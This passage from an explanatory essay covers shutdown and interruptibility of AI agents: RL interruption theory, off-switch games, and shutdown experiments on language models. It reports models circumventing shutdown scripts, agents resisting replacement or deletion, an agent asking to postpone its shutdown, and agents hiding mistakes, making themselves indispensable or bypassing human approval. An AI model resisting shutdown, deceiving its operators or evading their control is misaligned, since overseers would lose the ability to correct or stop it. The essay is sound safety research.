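Riedl and Harrison also explain why simpler remedies can fail. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors doesn't help if the robot once blocks the way to it by chance and finds that the run lasts longer and earns more reward. Giving the robot extra reward for each press has the same problem as a fixed reward for shutdown, which can be too low or too high.

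### How often the agent obeys the button

The number θ limits the chance that the agent obeys when someone presses the button. If θ were 1 from the start and the operator pressed the button whenever the agent reached a certain state, the agent would never try its other actions there and couldn't learn what they were worth. If θ stayed at 0.9, the agent could explore, but it would ignore a tenth of all presses forever. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise to 1 slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

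One of their schedules sets θ to 1 − c′/√n on the agent's nth visit to a state and has the agent explore at random with probability c/√n. Both constants, c and c′, are above 0 and at most 1. With c′ = 1, the agent has a 90% chance of obeying a press on its hundredth visit and a 99% chance on its ten-thousandth. The chance that it both ignores a press and explores is cc′/n. The sum of these chances over all visits is infinite, as the proof requires, but it grows very slowly. With two actions and both constants at 1, a million visits guarantee an average of only about seven exploratory tries of each action.

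A second schedule sets θ to 1 − c′/log t at step t, regardless of the state. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, the agent obeys about 93% of presses after a million steps, and would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 99%. A smaller c′ makes it more obedient from the start but slows its exploration. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster and still allow some guarantee of learning.

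θ is a setting inside the agent that matters only after someone has pressed the button, so it is not a hazard. If an operator has a 1% chance of pressing the button at each step, an agent with θ = 0.5 faces a 0.5% chance of interruption per step. Raising θ to 1 doubles the chance of interruption to 1%, even though the operator is no more likely to press the button.

### Where interruptions happen

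The warehouse robot learned to avoid going outside because people interrupted it only there. If they had also stopped it half the time while it sorted boxes inside, it would have averaged a reward of 0.3 inside and 0.5 outside, and kept fetching boxes. Interruptions that are equally likely everywhere reduce all rewards by about the same proportion, so they have little effect on which job an agent prefers.

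If shutdowns are equally likely in every state, an agent that learns about them becomes biased towards quick rewards, as it would under any constant hazard, but the shutdowns make it favour one state over another only when that state gives reward sooner. If shutdowns or pauses happen only in certain states, the agent also learns to avoid those states, even if they contain the most valuable work. In all these cases, an agent that learns how much reward it loses to interruptions has some reason to disable the system that causes them.

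Deleting the records of interrupted steps can introduce the opposite bias. Suppose an action is equally likely to earn a reward of 1 or to cause an accident with a reward of −3, and the operator stops the agent whenever there is an accident. The action's true average reward is −1. If the designers delete every interrupted step, only the successes remain, and the agent learns that the action is worth 1.

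### Several agents learning together

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. In its example, two self-driving cars travel along a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is too close behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which deters Adam from using his brake even though it still works. Bob's car accepts a small penalty for the short distance because it gets to drive faster.

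The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition. Their *dynamic safe interruptibility* requires that the agents can still explore without limit as θ approaches 1. It also requires that θ does not affect what an agent learns from a step, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action.

Q-learning satisfies this if every agent can see what all the others did, because it can then attribute a poor result to the right combination of actions. It fails if each agent sees only its own action. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if they match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1 but explores 10% of the time, choosing 0 in half of those cases. The first agent then earns a reward for 5% of its 0s. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 in 90% of rounds, that share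 falls to 0.5%, and the first agent can't tell that interruptions caused the drop.

The remedy is to signal to all agents when any of them is interrupted, and to leave those steps out of the training data. This avoids the bias in the accident example because El Mhamdi and colleagues' model allows an interruption to depend on the state in which an agent acts but not on the result of its action. Real operators, however, often interrupt because of the result.

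### An early test and the limits of the theory

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested two learning agents in a small simulated warehouse. Each agent got a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and lost 1 at every step. To get there, it had to cross a square where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted, which left it stuck for the rest of the 100-step run. It could prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the policy it actually follows, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

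Rainbow passed only after Leike and colleagues made a small change to its code. The interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, which got it nowhere, and the change ensured that Rainbow recorded the move up. It then learned, correctly, that moving up on that square was useless. If it had recorded the move it had chosen, it would have learned that moving left often failed and that the button prevented this.

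The theory also has limits that such a small test doesn't reveal. Orseau and Armstrong's results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states. They also describe only what happens in the limit, so an agent may avoid interruptions for a long time before the bias fades. An agent that tries every action infinitely often will try disabling its off switch if it can. If it can't undo this, the assumption that it can reach every state from every other fails.

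Some of these restrictions can be relaxed. Orseau and Armstrong prove the weak version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They leave open whether every kind of algorithm can be made safely interruptible, including methods that search directly for a good policy, which are common in training language-model agents. Interruptions at known times raise a different problem. If an operator stops a robot at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should prepare its work for the stop, so it needs to take the interruption into account without resisting it.

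### Do language models accept shutdown?

The language models in recent shutdown tests did not learn during the tests, so their behaviour reflects their earlier training and their instructions. Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive of the early experiments, in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

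Resistance depended heavily on the instructions. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also eliminated it. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that models resist shutdown when both the request and the reason for it are clear. That seems right for this task, since the models had instructions to finish the problems and no initial reason to think that stopping mattered more.

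Doubt about who sent the request has a similar effect. Biyani and colleagues gave their models a tool for checking requests. Without it, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Accepting every request would also be unsafe. When the researchers hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

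*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of decisions. A simulated person asked a tool-using agent to do something that would affect the agent itself, such as shutting down, handing its work to a replacement or reporting its own error. The paper counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the motive. It found self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes with 15 models. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, the step the person needed never happened. The count includes some behaviour that may be reasonable, such as handing the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases.

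Zhang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. Replacing permanent deletion with a restricted mode, in which the agent kept its settings and data, had the largest effect. It cut the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. An agent that maximises reward would show the same pattern, since it loses less if it can carry on in some form. But the reduction came from episodes in which the agents cited their own fate, which fell from 10% to 3% of all episodes, while those in which they cited the task stayed at 12%.

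Other people's interests also affected how often agents resisted. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A single rate of "resistance" therefore combines different motives, or at least different stated motives.

None of these experiments varied the hazard. In Schlatter and colleagues' test, the models knew that the next request would trigger the shutdown script. Biyani and colleagues inserted a request to stop. One of the eight features that Zhang and colleagues varied is called "Stochasticity", but it refers to the chance that the work will fail without the agent. The tournaments that varied the chance of a game ending didn't let the players prevent the ending.

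None of them varied only the time already run, either. Biyani and colleagues came closest by comparing early and late requests, but the results differed between models. On the command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% for requests in the first tenth of the record to 2.9% for those in the last, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 1.0% to 8.7%. Qwen's rate fell largely because it called the request suspicious less often, which has nothing to do with how much future the agent stood to lose.

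In a direct test, experimenters would tell the agent its chance of shutdown per step and let it give up some reward to disable the shutdown system. They would vary that chance and the number of steps the agent had already survived, while keeping the remaining work the same. If the agent maximised expected reward and believed the stated chance was constant, its choice could depend on that chance but not on the number of steps survived.

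## When the hazard depends on conduct, or the agent itself changes

In a test like that, the experimenters would fix the chance of shutdown in advance. Outside such tests, operators often shut an agent down because of its work, so its conduct affects its chance of shutdown even if it never touches the off switch. The agent may also change as it runs, which gives it more or less to lose from shutdown. Either of these can invalidate the earlier results, even if the agent knows every probability exactly.

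### Good behaviour from deterrence

Suppose the operator reads the transcripts and is more likely to shut the agent down if they look careless. The agent can transcribe carefully, for a reward of 1 per step at a hazard of 1%, or quickly, for a reward of 1.5 per step at a hazard of 2%. If the agent is perfectly patient, the value of each policy is its reward divided by its hazard.

| Policy | Reward per step | Hazard per step | Value |
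|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| Work fast | 1.5 | 2% | 75 |
| Work fast and spend a tenth of the output on hiding mistakes | 1.35 | 1% | 135 |
| Work fast with the shutdown system disabled | 1.5 | 0 | Infinite |

If only the first two policies are available, the agent works carefully, and it does so at every age because the hazard under each is constant. But it is careful only because it would lose future value if it were shut down. If the hazard were 1% either way, fast work would be worth 150 and the agent would choose it. An agent that was neutral about the length of its run would also work fast, since fast work yields more over a run of any length.

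Hiding mistakes serves the agent's purpose as well as being careful does, and here it benefits the agent more. An operator who sees only good transcripts can't tell whether the agent is careful or has learned to hide its mistakes. Even a careful agent may just not have found a way to hide them yet.

For the risk of shutdown to deter fast work, the agent must also give enough weight to future rewards. Fast work has a slightly higher value than careful work at γ = 0.99 (50.34 versus 50.25) and a clearly higher value at γ = 0.9 (12.7 versus 9.2).

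A single discount factor can't represent the hazard here, as Dewanto and Gallagher warned. If developers trained the transcriber without shutdowns and used a discount factor of 0.99 to represent a 1% hazard, it would value fast work at 150 and careful work at 100, and would never learn that fast work is riskier.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) explain what an operator would need besides an obedient agent. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might ignore a request to stop by opening a new chat window, or might steer the conversation so that the request never comes. They therefore also require *vigilance*, meaning that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent continue would do more harm than stopping it.

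An agent can get around both requirements by making itself indispensable. If the transcriber kept the only index to the archive in its own memory, a vigilant operator might have good reason to leave it running. Carey and Everitt add a third requirement, *caution*, which requires that shutting the agent down never leave people worse off on average than a neutral baseline. They prove that an agent meeting all three has a non-negative expected benefit for the human.

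### What a human decision tells the agent

A random shutdown carries no information about the agent's work, but a person's decision to shut the agent down may be evidence that the work was doing harm. An agent whose goal is to benefit that person can use this evidence.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model based on this difference. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It aims to maximize U but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, either approves the action or switches the robot off.

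*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the payoff is zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

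If a random device that blocks 40% of bookings replaces Alice's decision, it stops Rob as often as Alice would. But it blocks good and bad bookings alike, so submitting to it is worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Rob does better to bypass it and book.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the same contrast holds in general. If a rational human operates the switch, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If chance operates the switch, waiting is never strictly better. An exogenous hazard, constant or not, therefore gives the robot no reason of this kind to leave its off switch working.

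### How the reason to defer can disappear

Rob has less reason to ask as it learns what Alice likes. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she will want it. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5. If asking had a drawback worth more than 0.5, Rob would book outright.

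The same is true of errors in communication. If Rob might mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, asking is still worthwhile in the first example if the chance of a mistake is below about 31%. In the second, a chance of just over 1.2% is enough to make Rob book without asking. An assistant that deferred for its first thousand decisions might therefore stop, even though Alice is no more likely to make a mistake than before.

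Neth also questions whether agents will always value what they could learn by asking. The argument that they always will is similar to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, under which free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off on average. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is often computationally infeasible, and an agent that admits any chance of updating wrongly will do better to refuse free information in some situations. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also refuse, because evidence can be misleading.

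*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a more basic problem: the robot's model of human values may be wrong. In its example, a robot has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In the worst case, the robot counts a loss of 50 for the human as a gain of 54. An order to stop can inform the robot about the human's preferences, but whatever it learns, it still rates carrying on as better. Hard-wiring the robot to obey solves this version of the problem, but not one in which the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Carey argues for shutdown systems that would work as long as one small, verified component did, even if the rest of the robot's model of human values were wrong.

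### When the human and the AI know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

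| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from the question that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best joint plan, the AI therefore bypasses the person half the time.

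Giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks first. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan has the AI run one of the two types of code without asking. But if the AI can tell the person everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers.

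*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows how a warning can fail. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which its supervisor can't see. Retrieving an item from that shelf would be worth −840, but it would be worth 430 if the shelf were sound. The supervisor puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it. Asking her would lower the payoff by 100. The robot expects her to approve anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the retrieval goes ahead. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, it would ask and she would stop the retrieval.

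Over repeated rounds, the supervisor can learn from accidents and from the robot's questions. She can then make a different decision about the same shelf and the same proposal because her beliefs have changed.

### An agent that improves with practice

A learning agent can also have more to lose later in its run. Suppose the transcriber's reward grows by 0.5% per step, from 1 at the start, with γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01. Its value after t steps is

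V_t = 1.005^t / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.005).

This is about 67 at the start and 181 after 200 steps. The hazard is the same throughout, but the agent loses 2.7 times as much if it is shut down at the later step.

A penalty that deters the agent while it is a novice may therefore be too small once it becomes an expert. If the agent could remove the hazard immediately, it would gain about 131 at the start and 356 after 200 steps. A single penalty of 200 for disabling the system would be enough at the start but not after 200 steps.

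Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a design in which the amount of task reward at stake shouldn't affect whether the agent defers to the human. The agent has five separate goals, with deference first, preserving access to the off switch second and the task last. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. This requires a limit on the task reward. A reward that grew by 0.5% per step would eventually exceed any limit, so the designers would have to cap it.

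Finite tasks usually have the opposite effect from growing skill. If the archive holds only 200 letters and the transcriber is rewarded for each one, it has less to gain from continuing as it nears the end. If it instead receives all 200 units only when it finishes, it has more to gain from continuing with each letter it completes. The table gives the agent's value in each case, with γ = 0.99 and a constant 1% hazard.

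| | At the start | After 100 steps | After 180 steps | After 199 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless archive, constant skill | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Endless archive, reward grows 0.5% per step | 67 | 110 | 164 | 180 |
| 200 letters, paid for each letter | 49 | 44 | 17 | 1 |
| 200 letters, paid only on completion | 4 | 27 | 137 | 200 |

Many software tasks resemble the last row, since a half-finished repair may be worth nothing. Kimi K3 asked to delay its shutdown because its fix was complete but not yet submitted, which fits this pattern.

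### Does knowledge belong in the state?

A defender of the constant-hazard result can reply that these examples compare different states, because the state should include the agent's skill, its beliefs and the number of letters left. Tong includes the joint beliefs of the supervisor and the robot in the state. With these included, an agent in exactly the same state at two dates assigns its future the same value at both.

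The reply is correct, but it means the theorem applies to few cases. An agent that keeps learning and never forgets is never in the same state twice, so the theorem implies nothing about how its value at the thousandth letter compares with its value at the first.

The result still applies to agents whose developers reset them. If a model's weights are fixed and it starts each job with an empty memory, its hundredth job can begin in the same state as its first, as long as the job and its surroundings are the same. The result also applies approximately to an agent that has stopped improving and has a very long task ahead of it. It applies less well to a system that carries notes from one job to the next, even if the system's weights never change.

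### Measuring whether failures have a constant hazard

Whether real AI agents face a constant hazard is an empirical question, and the closest research so far is about how they fail at long tasks. The data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR. The study measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it, and an agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

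Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would take to do the task. The agent's 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon is ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR found that the ratio was generally between about 0.17 and 0.25.

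Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's more flexible one, but did not test this formally. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 if the hazard is constant and below 1 if it declines. The estimate was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

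The choice of curve matters most for very reliable performance. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted about equally well, each fitting better for seven models. But Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length METR's curve implies.

A shape below 1 may not mean that the risk falls as an agent works through a task. Ord noted in 2025 that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. The hazard could then be constant within every task and still appear to decline across the whole set, just as the shutdown rate fell across the mixed group of transcribers. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with a shape below 1 can never rule out this explanation. Even a hazard that rises within each task could produce the same curve.

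Under Zhao's model, if the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt succeeds at a task twice as long. Zhao tested this on METR's records and found no evidence of a declining hazard, but some evidence of a rising one for the most capable models. In the newer of two data releases, that evidence disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

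Zhao's method also assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same steps in a short task, and his experiments contradict this. He gave Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the first 24 identical. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one. The gap was larger for gpt-oss-20b, which was given chains of 48 and 96. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Success rates for whole tasks therefore can't show whether the hazard is constant within a task.

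These studies measure task failures, and an agent that fails a task may keep running to the end without anyone stopping it. They also use human working time rather than the time the agent has been running. Even if failures fit a half-life perfectly, that would not be evidence that operators shut agents down at a constant rate.

A similar study of shutdowns would need to record when every agent started, and when and why each one stopped. It would have to separate permanent shutdowns from pauses, and operators' decisions from crashes and scheduled stops. It would also have to include agents that finished their work or were still running, because leaving them out would make the hazard look too high. The records of 870 cloud machines described earlier meet some of these requirements, but no operator was judging the machines' work.

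Zhao's results suggest two further requirements. Researchers would need repeated runs of the same agent under the same operator, to avoid mistaking a mixture of strict and lenient operators for a falling hazard. They would also need to record the quality of the agent's work at fixed points during each run. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether operators had come to trust the agent more or the agent had started to behave better.
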